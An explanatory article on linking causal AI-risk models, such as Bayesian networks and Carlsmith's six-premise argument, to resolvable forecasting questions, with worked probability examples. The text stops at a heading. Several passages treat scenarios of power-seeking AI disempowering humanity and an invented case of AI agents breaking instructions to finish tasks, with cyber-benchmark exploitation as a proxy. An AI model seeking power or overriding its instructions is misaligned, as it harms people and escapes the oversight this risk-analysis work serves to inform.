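# Linking Causal Risk Models to Resolvable Forecasting Questions and Updating Them on Evidence

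## The parts of the method and the probability it uses

A causal risk model is a diagram of the events and conditions that could lead to some harm, with arrows showing which ones influence others. Engineers have used such diagrams for nuclear reactors since the 1970s, and in the 2020s researchers began to draw them for harms from artificial intelligence (AI), such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control over AI systems. Much of what goes into these diagrams can't be measured directly, such as the tendency of AI systems to ignore their instructions. Forecasters therefore attach questions to the diagram that will have a definite answer by a set date. As the answers come in, the rules of probability determine how much the estimated probability of the harm should change.

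The method combines risk modelling with forecasting. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as building scenarios, which map the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. In forecasting, people put numerical probabilities on future events and are later scored on their accuracy.

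### Why not forecast the catastrophe directly

Forecasters learn from their scores, and a catastrophe gives them almost nothing to score.

The outcome may be decades away. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance: the questions that matter most to policy can take decades to settle, and those that settle quickly are of debatable relevance. An extreme case is *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting site Metaculus in which people forecast whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The series closes in July 2100, so few people who answer today can expect to learn from the result.

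The event may also be so rare that a clean record proves little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. This figure could only be an estimate, because US commercial plants had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. Even if the true rate had been ten times higher, the chance of seeing no melt in that time would have been about 90%. Reactors at least provide dozens of cases to observe, whereas a global catastrophe offers a single trial. If it doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 3% chance will look almost as good as one who gave it 0.3%.

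Argument does not reliably fill the gap either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) discuss threats to humanity for four months. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

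Forecasts of nearer events can be scored sooner, and some of those events are evidence about the distant one. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, gives the example of whether climate change will cause more than two billion people to die or lose their homes by 2100. That question can't be settled soon, but the average global temperature in 2040 will be known sixty years earlier and would help a forecaster estimate the answer. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* recommends using clusters of such nearer-term questions as early signs of which future is coming, since forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

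Scores on the substitute question, the 2040 temperature, show who is good at forecasting temperature, but the link from temperature to deaths and displacement remains a judgement that can't be scored before 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that nobody yet knows how fast such links weaken with distance. The links therefore need to be stated openly as numbers that other people can dispute, which is the main use of the diagram.

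### Nodes, arrows, proxies and questions

A *node* is one event, condition or quantity in the model. An *arrow* from one node to another means that the first influences the second. The *top outcome* is the harm whose probability the modeller ultimately wants to estimate. McCaslin and colleagues call it the "ultimate question".

Some nodes are publicly reported events, but others cannot be observed directly. For a hidden node, the modeller needs a *proxy*, which is something observable whose value is evidence about that node. A *resolvable question* has a deadline, a criterion and a source that settle its answer beyond reasonable dispute. *Operationalisation* means turning a vague claim into such a question. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of "major progress in interpretability by 2030", where interpretability is the study of what goes on inside AI models. This claim cannot be resolved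 until someone defines what counts as major.

A proxy is easy to confuse with a resolvable question. The best score any AI system has reached on a test is a proxy for skill. "Will any system score above 80% on this test by 31 December 2027, according to the test's public leaderboard?" is a resolvable question about that proxy.

Modellers can also include the proxy in the diagram. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett and colleagues model cyberattacks with nodes for scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of AI systems' skill at hacking. Setting these nodes to the best current scores gives the expected annual losses when attackers have today's best AI. Setting them to the maximum gives the expected losses when attackers have an AI too capable for the tests to measure. Touzet and colleagues insist that the scores are only the starting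 point of the calculation, because a test score measures a source of danger but not who would attack, whom they would attack or by what route.

### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

Each arrow gets its strength from conditional probabilities. The probability of H given E, written P(H | E), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that E is true:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is above zero.

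The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates conditional probability with American deaths in the year 2000. About 275 million Americans were alive on 1 January, and 2.4 million of them died that year, so an American picked at random had a 0.87% chance of dying. Of the 16.6 million aged 75 or over, 1.36 million died, so the chance of dying given that age was 8.2%. The reverse probability, that a person who died was 75 or over, was 57%. People easily confuse the two probabilities, and the difference matters a lot here because forecasters often need one but find the other easier to estimate.

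Conditional probabilities can also be put back together into an unconditional one:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

This is a weighted average over two possible worlds, one with E and one without. It can differ from the probability the same person gives when asked directly. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a forecaster who first gives some outcome 10%. The forecaster then estimates the probability of a related event, and of the outcome with and without that event, and these estimates give a weighted average of 13%. The two figures contradict each other because no new information arrived between them, and the forecaster has to decide which to trust.

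Bayes' rule converts one direction of conditional probability into the other. It is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds of H given E = odds of H × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The probability of the claim is called the *prior* before the evidence is taken into account and the *posterior* afterwards. For the random American, the prior odds of dying in 2000 were about 1 to 114. Of those who died, 57% were 75 or over, compared with 5.6% of those who survived. The likelihood ratio for being 75 or over is therefore about 10, which brings the odds to roughly 1 to 11.2, the same 8.2% probability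 as before. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Karger and colleagues give the example of the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series, which has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that an AI catastrophe will occur.

Using odds separates a person's prior from the strength of the evidence, which people tend to mix up in an argument. Suppose one person gives a claim 1% and another gives it 50%, and they agree that a certain report has a likelihood ratio of 4. After the report, the first should be at about 4% and the second at 80%. Both have reasoned correctly but still disagree, and they now know that the disagreement comes from their priors, so they can argue about those.

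### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network extends this arithmetic to a whole diagram. The standard account is by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose encyclopedia entry *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 2011) dates from 1997. It describes a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows are causal or informational dependencies. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Each node has a probability for every combination of values of its direct causes, called its parents, and these probabilities make up its *conditional probability table*. In Kevin Murphy's tutorial *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks*, wet grass has two parents, a sprinkler and rain, and its table gives a probability of 0.9 that the grass is wet when the sprinkler is on and it isn't raining. A node without parents needs only an unconditional probability.

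Pearl's own garden has five nodes. The season influences whether rain falls and whether the sprinkler is on, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement may be slippery. No arrow runs from the season to the slipperiness. That absence is a substantive claim: for someone who already knows whether the pavement is wet, the season adds nothing about how slippery it is. Claims of this kind are what make the arithmetic manageable, because the probability of any complete state of affairs becomes a product with one factor per node:

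P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

If each of the five variables has two values, they can combine in 32 ways. The diagram reduces the number of probabilities someone has to supply from 31 to 11.

Evidence can enter at any node, and it changes probabilities both along the arrows and against them. For example, observing a slippery pavement makes rain more probable, although the arrows run from rain to pavement. Proxies depend on this updating against the arrows. A modeller usually draws a proxy as an effect of a hidden node, so observing the proxy changes the probability of the hidden node and of everything else that node influences, including the top outcome.

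None of this requires the arrows to be causal. McCaslin and colleagues, whose conditional trees are a simplified kind of Bayesian network, did not require their interviewees to use only causal links. Causation matters when someone wants to intervene. In Pearl's sprinkler example, a person who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, unless they switched it on themselves. Pearl represents this intervention by deleting the arrow into the sprinkler before calculating the probabilities.

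Such networks have limits, several of which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes. A node's probability table can grow exponentially with its number of parents. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no parents needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. The networks also can't contain loops, which makes it awkward to model attackers and defenders who adapt to each other. In a domain with little history, the probabilities usually have to come from experts, who find it hard to give well-calibrated ones.

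### From reactor safety to AI

The practice of breaking a feared event into smaller ones and estimating the probability of each goes back to the reactor study of 1975, directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. His team used methods that the US Department of Defense and NASA had developed over the previous decade. *Event trees* start from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branch forward according to which safety systems then work. To estimate the chance that a given safety system would fail, the team used *fault trees*, which start from that failure and work backward to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. This allowed the team to use data on pumps and valves when there was none on the failure of whole systems. The team admitted that it could not prove it had covered every possible accident sequence.

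In a short history also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian Thomas Wellock recounts how an outside review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but called some of its calculations "indefensible". The review also attacked the study's summary for a confident tone that hid the uncertainty in the numbers, and the Commission disavowed the summary. Two months later, in 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island involved a small loss of coolant and operator errors, both of which the study had identified as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. This suggests that the study's diagram was more useful than its probability estimates.

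Pearl dates Bayesian networks to the late 1970s, when researchers in a different field wanted to model how a reader combines expectations about meaning with the marks on the page. His book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) set out the general theory. The networks made it easier than the engineers' trees did to combine different kinds of evidence and to revise every estimate when new evidence arrived.

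Researchers brought the two lines of work together in the 2020s to study AI risk. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) applies the reactor engineers' approach to AI and names Bayesian networks as a promising next step for risks whose pathways overlap. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps, from choosing a scenario to estimating total harm. It uses test scores as "key risk indicators" to set values in the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI system's contribution to cybercrime has become intolerable, and works through phishing as a case.

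Risk modeling methods inherited from reactor safety may not suit general-purpose AI well. Reactor engineers could list most of the ways a plant might fail, and they knew that a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt. Nobody has a comparable list for general-purpose AI systems, which work in open-ended settings. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues describe the field as nascent and many of its core design choices as unresolved, including which kind of diagram suits which kind of risk.

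### An invented example

A small network is enough to show the parts of the method. It concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Everything in the network is invented, including the probabilities, which are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates.

| Node | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| M | Widely deployed AI agents often break instructions when that helps finish a task | 0.30 |
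| S | A serious incident that the operators fail to contain happens by the end of 2028 | 0.40 if M is true, 0.05 if not |
| H | An incident costing more than $10 billion happens by the end of 2030 | 0.15 if S is true, 0.01 if not |

H is the top outcome. The arrows run from M to S and from S to H, and the right-hand column holds the conditional probability tables. The weighted average from earlier gives the probability of a serious incident:

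P(S) = 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.12 + 0.035 = 0.155.

The same step, taken once more, gives the top outcome:

P(H) = 0.155 × 0.15 + 0.845 × 0.01 = 0.02325 + 0.00845 = 0.0317.

The model starts with a 3.17% chance of the $10 billion incident. More than a quarter of that comes from the branch in which no serious incident happens by the end of 2028. The risk would not fall to zero in that case, because H covers two more years and the first serious incident could also be the $10 billion one.

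The model also determines how much the probability of H depends on M. If M were certainly true, the probability of H would be 0.40 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.01, or 6.6%. If M were certainly false, it would be 1.7%. Evidence that bears on H only through M cannot move the estimate outside that range.

Because the model has no arrow directly from M to H, it assumes that a serious incident is equally likely to lead to a $10 billion one whether or not agents often break instructions. This may be wrong, since agents that often break instructions may tend to cause several incidents, or worse ones. If they do, the modeller should add the arrow, which would give H two parents and its table four probabilities instead of two.

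M is the hidden node. It describes a general tendency across many products and users, and no single observation settles it. The example therefore has one proxy question, Q1: by 30 June 2027, will at least three of five named developers report a serious unauthorised action by one of their agents in ordinary use? (A real version would name the five and say what counts as "serious".) In the diagram Q1 hangs from M by an arrow of its own, with these probabilities:

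P(Q1 = yes | M) = 0.60 and P(Q1 = yes | not M) = 0.15.

Neither figure is extreme, because developers whose agents often misbehave may not notice or report it, and those whose agents rarely misbehave may still have a bad case to report if they have enough users. The likelihood ratio of a yes is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4, and that of a no is 0.40 / 0.85, or about 0.47. A yes would therefore be somewhat stronger evidence for M than a no would be against it.

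The overall probability of a yes follows as before:

P(Q1 = yes) = 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.18 + 0.105 = 0.285.

Forecasters who have never seen the model can challenge this last number straight away by giving their own probability for Q1. If they settle on 60%, either they or the model's tables are wrong about something. Q1 resolves in mid-2027, up to three and a half years before anyone can score the 3.17%.

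## Drawing the causal model

In a real project, unlike in the invented three-node network, the modeller has to choose the nodes. Jackson and colleagues advise care at this stage because such choices are hard to revisit. The modeller has to decide what counts as the harm, what could cause it, how far back to trace the causes and what kind of diagram to draw.

### From the harm back to its causes

The top outcome needs a threshold and a date. Two people who give an "AI disaster" probabilities of 1% and 30% may disagree about the future, or they may just be picturing disasters of different sizes. California's Senate Bill 53 offers one threshold, defining catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The date matters because a later deadline can only raise the probability that the event will have happened by then.

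In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power over humans will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He chose that date so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or refuted. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. No forecasting site could resolve a question that relied on this definition. Carlsmith concedes that his wording is too loose for prediction markets, but he also warns that overly precise versions can exclude scenarios that matter. For example, a damage threshold of $1 trillion would exclude a quiet loss of control that cost very little at first.

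The modeller works backwards from the top outcome, asking what could cause each node and whether there are other causes. In the invented network, the $10 billion incident could follow from an earlier serious incident, or from a criminal using an obedient AI agent to attack a bank. The second route has no node of its own, so the 1% chance of H without S has to include it. Working backwards misses causes that don't come to mind when someone starts from the harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* therefore has assessors also work forwards, from what an AI system can do to the harm that might follow.

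Every cause has causes of its own, so the modeller has to decide where to stop. One minimum requirement is that the diagram can represent the arguments people are having. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) gives the example of a rocket aimed at the Moon. A model with a stationary Moon can't be used to assess the argument that the rocket will miss because the Moon moves, however good its physics is otherwise. Similarly, the invented network can't represent the argument that developers will restrict their agents after a first serious incident, because it has no arrow from S back to the agents' behaviour. Beyond that minimum, an extra node is worth adding only if it makes some probability easier to estimate.

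### Multiplying premises

The simplest model is a chain of premises. Carlsmith's has six, and he estimates the probability of each one given that all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, that make plans, and that understand what power would do for them | 65% |
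| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

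The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Each probability is conditional on the premises before it, so multiplying them does not assume that the premises are independent. The product can be wrong, though, if the person supplying the numbers doesn't fully imagine the earlier premises coming true. Carlsmith lists this as a possible bias, and the invented network shows how large the error can be. The chance that M, S and H are all true is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.15, or 1.8%. Someone who ignored the conditions would multiply the overall probabilities, 0.30 × 0.155 × 0.0317, and get 0.15%, about a twelfth of the correct figure.

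The correct 1.8% is still below the 3.17% for H because a chain counts only the case in which every link holds. The other 43% of the risk comes from cases where M or S is false. Carlsmith accepts that the product of his own probabilities is a lower bound for this reason. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without strong incentives, or systems that fall short of premise 1 might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but calls the adjustment unprincipled.

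The number of links also affects the result, because people hesitate to give very high probabilities. If they never go above 90%, six premises can't yield more than 53% and twelve can't yield more than 28%. To check for this, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also wrote versions in which each premise is that things go well. Those versions don't provide a check, because every number in them is 100% minus its counterpart in the original, so the results had to match. His test with low and high values for the premises was more informative, giving answers from about 1% to about 40%.

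Some critics object to how Carlsmith divided up the problem. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that his premises direct attention to avoiding a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely, and that this may bias everyone's estimates downwards. The researcher Nate Soares similarly thinks that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires a long list of things to go right. Others reply that humanity has survived earlier threats without completing any such list. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) takes much the same argument as Carlsmith's but divides it differently, making AI systems' awareness of their own situation a precondition and replacing his comparison of difficulty with the simpler claim that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals. A forecaster could easily give the two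 versions inconsistent probabilities.

### Trees, networks and influence diagrams

Other kinds of diagram keep more of the routes to harm.

| Diagram | What it can represent | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of premises | One route to the harm, step by step | Every other route |
| Event tree | The different ways events can unfold from one starting event | Starting events that nobody listed |
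| Fault tree | Combinations of smaller failures, joined by AND and OR, that produce a larger one | Timing, and common causes of several failures |
| Bayesian network | Several causes per node, common causes, and evidence about any node | Feedback, and how weak the grounds for a table may be |
| Influence diagram | The same, plus decisions and how good or bad each outcome is | The same, plus disagreement about what counts as good |

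Common causes can change a risk estimate a lot. Suppose a harm requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails 10% of the time. Both fail together 1% of the time if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always have the same cause. Jackson and colleagues expect strong correlations in AI, since a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection, yet most current models treat such steps as independent. In a Bayesian network, the modeller can represent this correlation by adding a node for general capability with an arrow to each step.

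Trees are also hard to apply to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* points out that modern AI systems don't divide into components with known failure rates, and that they can fail in ways that the diagram doesn't include. Fault trees probably suit the equipment around an AI system, such as monitoring and shutdown mechanisms, better than the system itself.

An influence diagram is useful when someone has a choice to make. In the invented network, a regulator could add a decision node for whether to require incident reports, and a value node for the costs of reporting and of the harm. A Bayesian network can also include protective measures, as the Berkeley network for cybercrime thresholds does, but its user has to compare the options outside the diagram. Jackson and colleagues warn that when two groups model the same risk with different diagrams, even their results are hard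 to compare.

### The cost of detail

Each yes/no parent doubles the size of a node's table, so a node with six parents needs 64 probabilities. If the six causes fall naturally into two groups of three, the modeller can reduce this to 20 by giving each group an intermediate node. The two intermediate tables then have eight entries each, and the final table has four. This works only if each cause affects the final node entirely through its group's intermediate node.

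The number of possible correlations also grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five parameters to 45 with ten. Describing these correlations takes further parameters, which Jackson and colleagues note may be too uncertain to make the exercise worthwhile. Many of the experts at their workshop doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, which can look more accurate than they are. Because data are limited, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* has assessors choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than exact probabilities.

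Modellers also save effort by leaving scenarios out. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* explains that the research organisation SaferAI, for example, models representative cyberattacks because it cannot model every attack. Adding up the risk from only the selected scenarios is likely to underestimate the total risk. The workshop experts thought such lower bounds could still be used to compare protective measures, but were a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

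### Loops and time

A Bayesian network can't contain a loop, such as the one between attacks and defences, because the probabilities it gives may not add up to 1. Suppose strong defences cut the chance of a successful attack from 80% to 20%, while a successful attack raises the chance of strong defences from 30% to 90%. If each node is the other's parent, the network's formula multiplies these two conditional probabilities for each of the four possible combinations. The results add up to 0.64, so they are not a valid probability distribution.

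Giving each node a date removes the loop. This year's attacks influence next year's defences, which influence next year's attacks, and no arrow points back in time. In the invented network, M would become two nodes, one for how agents behave now and one for how they behave in 2029. S can then influence the later node, which lets the diagram include the argument that developers will react to a serious incident. If the earlier M also influences the later one, and both the later M and S influence H, the network needs 11 probabilities instead of five. Carlsmith's chain has no dated copies of its nodes, and his expectation that smaller failures will serve as warnings and prompt some response is included only within his 65% for premise 4.

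Jackson and colleagues describe dated nodes as feasible but resource-intensive. A team can instead keep a simple diagram and redraw it often, or switch to a computer simulation of attackers and defenders who react to each other. Some workshop experts feared the field has too few resources to keep its models up to date.

### Mapping a whole debate

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to fit the debate about catastrophic AI risk into a single diagram. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), extends an earlier map of the main disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. MTAIR's diagram, whose arrows need not be causal, starts with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence. It then covers the possible routes to highly capable AI, how suddenly progress might come, whether trained systems might develop their own goals, and which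 safety research could help. It ends with several ways of losing control of AI.

The team built the map in software that could hold probabilities, but still had to obtain them from experts. In a late post in the project's series, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the team asked readers how to do this. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* later described a numerical model that covers much less than the map. It contains Carlsmith's argument plus some "outside view" considerations, which are rough comparisons with other cases, such as what happened to other species when humans became more intelligent than them. Users decide how much weight each view gets. Some considerations appear in the diagram only as undefined nodes with dashed arrows and are not used in the calculation.

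The model's most useful feature is how it handles disagreement. Open Philanthropy had asked several reviewers for their probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. Their answers implied very different risks, with a median of 9.15%, and a few reviewers had no total because they were reluctant to accept his choice of premises. For each of the six premises, the software fits a curve to the answers and treats it as a distribution of expert opinion. It then multiplies these distributions together. In the result, half of expert opinion is below 1% and a tenth is above 15%.

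When the team added more and more uncertainty around Carlsmith's own figures, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%. This doesn't mean that uncertainty makes the world safer. The mean hardly moved, and the mean is what matters to anyone who needs a single probability for a decision. The fall in the median also depends on the framing. If the model instead treats survival as requiring six things to go right, adding uncertainty makes catastrophe look more likely.

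The mean is steady only because the model treats opinions on the six premises as independent, which the team concedes they probably aren't. If one expert gives all six premises 90% and another gives them all 10%, the average for each premise is 50%, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6%. But multiplying each expert's own numbers gives 53% for the first and almost zero for the second, which average 27%. If pessimists about one premise tend to be pessimists about the rest, the MTAIR model makes the average expert look more optimistic than they are.

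### Extracting models from text

Drawing these models by hand is slow. Meyer's (2025) master's thesis in philosophy and economics, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents AMTAIR, a program that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. The language model first lists the claims in a text and the arrows between them, and a person can correct this outline before the program adds probabilities. The program then writes a question for every entry in the network's probability tables, and the language model answers from the text, translating words such as "likely" into probabilities. According to the thesis's implementation chapter, *AMTAIR*, the program fills any gaps by assuming as little as possible, which means 50% for a yes/no claim with no other information. That would be far too high for most catastrophes. AMTAIR produced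 a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows from Carlsmith's report.

In the clearest test in the thesis, two people with experience in logic separately drew networks from a paper on how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. They agreed almost perfectly on the main causes and arrows, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. This is weak evidence about the program, but it suggests that prose conveys the structure of an argument much better than its probabilities. Anyone using such a tool would do well to take the arrows from the text and get the probabilities elsewhere.

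Each reader took four to six hours, while AMTAIR processed the same paper in under two minutes. The quality of its output is less clear. Meyer reports that the program found Carlsmith's main causal chain, but leaves full validation to future work. The thesis's summary of results describes what tests "would likely reveal", and its figure of 70–80% structural accuracy is a level at which the program might be useful, not a measurement. The *Discussion* chapter adds that the program can miss unstated connections in a text. It also proposes testing the program on deliberately misleading texts, but reports no such tests.

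The thesis contains mistakes that simple arithmetic can catch. Its example with rain, a sprinkler and wet grass gives a 45% chance that the sprinkler is on and a 32% chance that the grass is wet, but the conditional tables imply 32% for the sprinkler and 45% for the grass. The background chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, lists Carlsmith's probabilities as 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. These are not the numbers in his report, and they multiply to 6.4%, not the 5% that the chapter gives. Somebody should check the network against the source and recalculate the totals, whether a person or a program drew it.

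### More than one model

Every diagram leaves something out, so the workshop experts leaned towards using several. Different questions also need different models. A regulator deciding whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is clear near the threshold, whereas comparing protective measures requires one that accurately shows the paths they would block.

Comparing several models of the same risk can also help test them. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should rise if models with different assumptions give similar answers, and that if the answers differ, the difference shows which assumptions matter. Two models may give different estimates of annual damage but still rank three protective measures in the same order, which may be all that a decision requires. Agreement counts for less when the models share assumptions, and *A Model-based Approach to AI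 Existential Risk* warns that arguments about AI risk nearly always overlap in this way. Weather forecasters combine their models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Models of AI catastrophe have no such record, so for now their weights would be a matter of judgement.

### Which way the arrows point

A proxy can be a cause or an effect of a hidden node. Both kinds are evidence about the node, but they combine with other evidence differently.

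Q1 in the invented network is an effect of M. Suppose a second effect, Q2, also has a likelihood ratio of 4 and is connected to Q1 only through M. The ratios then multiply, so if both questions resolve yes, the combined ratio is 16 and the probability of M rises from 30% to 87%.

Suppose M has two possible causes: developers reward agents only for finishing tasks (A), and customers routinely switch off the agents' restrictions (B). Each has a 20% chance of being true, independently of the other. Let the probability of M be 10% with neither cause, 65% with either one alone and 70% with both, which keeps its overall probability at 30%. Learning only that A is true raises the probability of M to 66%, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, and learning only that B is true does the same. Applying both ratios to the initial 30% would give 90%, but the correct figure is 70%, because adding the second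 cause raises the probability by only five percentage points.

Once an effect is known to have happened, learning that one of its causes is true can make another cause less likely. If someone establishes that M is true, the probability of A rises from 20% to 44%. If they then learn that B is also true, the probability of A falls back to 21%, because B already accounts for M. By contrast, M's effects, Q1 and Q2, are evidence about each other only while M is uncertain.

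The direction of the arrows also affects how many probabilities the modeller has to estimate. Each proxy that is an effect of M requires two new probabilities, so ten of them require 20. If the ten proxies were causes of M instead, M would need a table with 1,024 entries. However, the modeller can't choose the direction for convenience. A proxy may also have causes other than M. If a new law requires developers to report incidents, Q1 becomes more likely whether or not M is true, and a yes on Q1 will usually be weaker evidence for M than before.

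## Choosing proxies and writing questions that resolve

Most proxies, like Q1, can change for reasons unrelated to the node they stand for, so the modeller should compare several before writing a question about any of them. The comparison should cover each proxy's likelihood ratio, how early it gives warning, how much it costs to measure, and how easily an interested party can manipulate it.

### Kinds of proxy

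| Proxy | Strength of evidence | Lead time | Cost | Openness to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Good on what AI can do, poor on what people will do with it | Long | Low | High once developers train for the test |
| Incident counts | High for large incidents, low for small ones | Short, since harm has begun | Moderate | High, since companies choose what to report |
| Expert surveys | Depends on the experts, but can cover nodes that nothing else measures | Long | Moderate to high | Moderate, through the choice of experts and wording |
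| Economic series | Usually low, since sales rise for many reasons | Long | Low | Low, though definitions vary |
| Official acts, such as laws and formal announcements | Varies with the motives of whoever acts | Usually short | Low | High for whoever decides when to act |

These ratings are rough and depend on the node. A new law is weak evidence that AI agents misbehave, but if the node is about whether governments will respond, the law is the outcome being forecast.

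Murray and colleagues compared benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for AI systems, with red-teaming and uplift studies. In red-teaming, experts try to make a system do something harmful. Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Both give more information about the danger than benchmarks do, but they are expensive, and their results apply to one AI model and soon go out of date. Benchmarks are cheap to run on every new model, but, as Jackson and colleagues also stress, their scores measure only the model's capability.

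Incidents are closer to the harm, but some are too close to give early warning. The conditional trees study by McCaslin and colleagues turned experts' ideas about warning signs into forecasting questions. One is about AI systems unintentionally killing more than a million people within a year, followed by a weak global response. A yes would be overwhelming evidence of danger but would come too late for many purposes.

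Surveys can serve as proxies for nodes that nobody knows how to measure. Another question in the study would have the heads of safety at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the research organisation ARC estimate the chance that building highly capable AI with existing techniques would lead to extinction. It resolves yes if their median answer is above 50%. These people know the technology well, but most work for companies that would not want such a result publicised, which may bias their answers.

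Economic series still depend on someone's definitions, even though they look more objective. One question from the study resolves yes if revenue from deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, at least doubles over every two-year period from 2023 to 2030. An estimate from any one of four market research firms is enough for a yes, even if the other three report slower growth.

Official acts are easy to verify, but the actor may have an interest in the result. For comparison, McCaslin's team looked at popular questions from forecasting sites. One was whether OpenAI will announce by June 2027 that it has solved the core technical problems of keeping superintelligent AI under control. Anyone could check this quickly, but a yes would partly reflect how OpenAI chooses to publicize its work.

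### Screening the cyber benchmarks

SaferAI needed tests of hacking skill for its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It looked for benchmarks that were:

- unsaturated, with the best AI systems scoring well below the maximum, so that the test could still separate stronger systems from weaker ones;
- credible, as judged by signs such as citations and a place on influential leaderboards;
- relevant to the steps of an attack, with tasks that resemble real ones;
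- statically scored, meaning that a fixed rule marks the answers (if another AI system does the marking, an update to that system makes old and new scores incomparable);
- rankable by difficulty, so that the hardest task a system can solve sums up its skill.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lists 24 benchmarks that the team considered. The team rejected most of them because they consist of multiple-choice questions, which are unlike the tasks attackers face, or because an AI system marks the answers. The two it used are Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to find them. In BountyBench, the AI system being tested has to detect, exploit or patch each flaw.

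Even these two didn't fit perfectly. Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, but some tasks take long only because they are tedious. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked an expert to check part of the result.

A larger problem is that neither benchmark covers social engineering, or tricking people into handing over passwords or money. Two of SaferAI's nine scenarios involve phishing, one by amateurs and the other by somewhat more capable criminals. For social engineering steps, the models use skill at breaking into software as a proxy for skill at deceiving employees. The team calls this a limitation and assumes that progress on one gives some indication of progress on the other. That is plausible for general-purpose AI, which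 tends to improve at many things together, but less so for a system trained mostly on code.

### How fast a benchmark wears out

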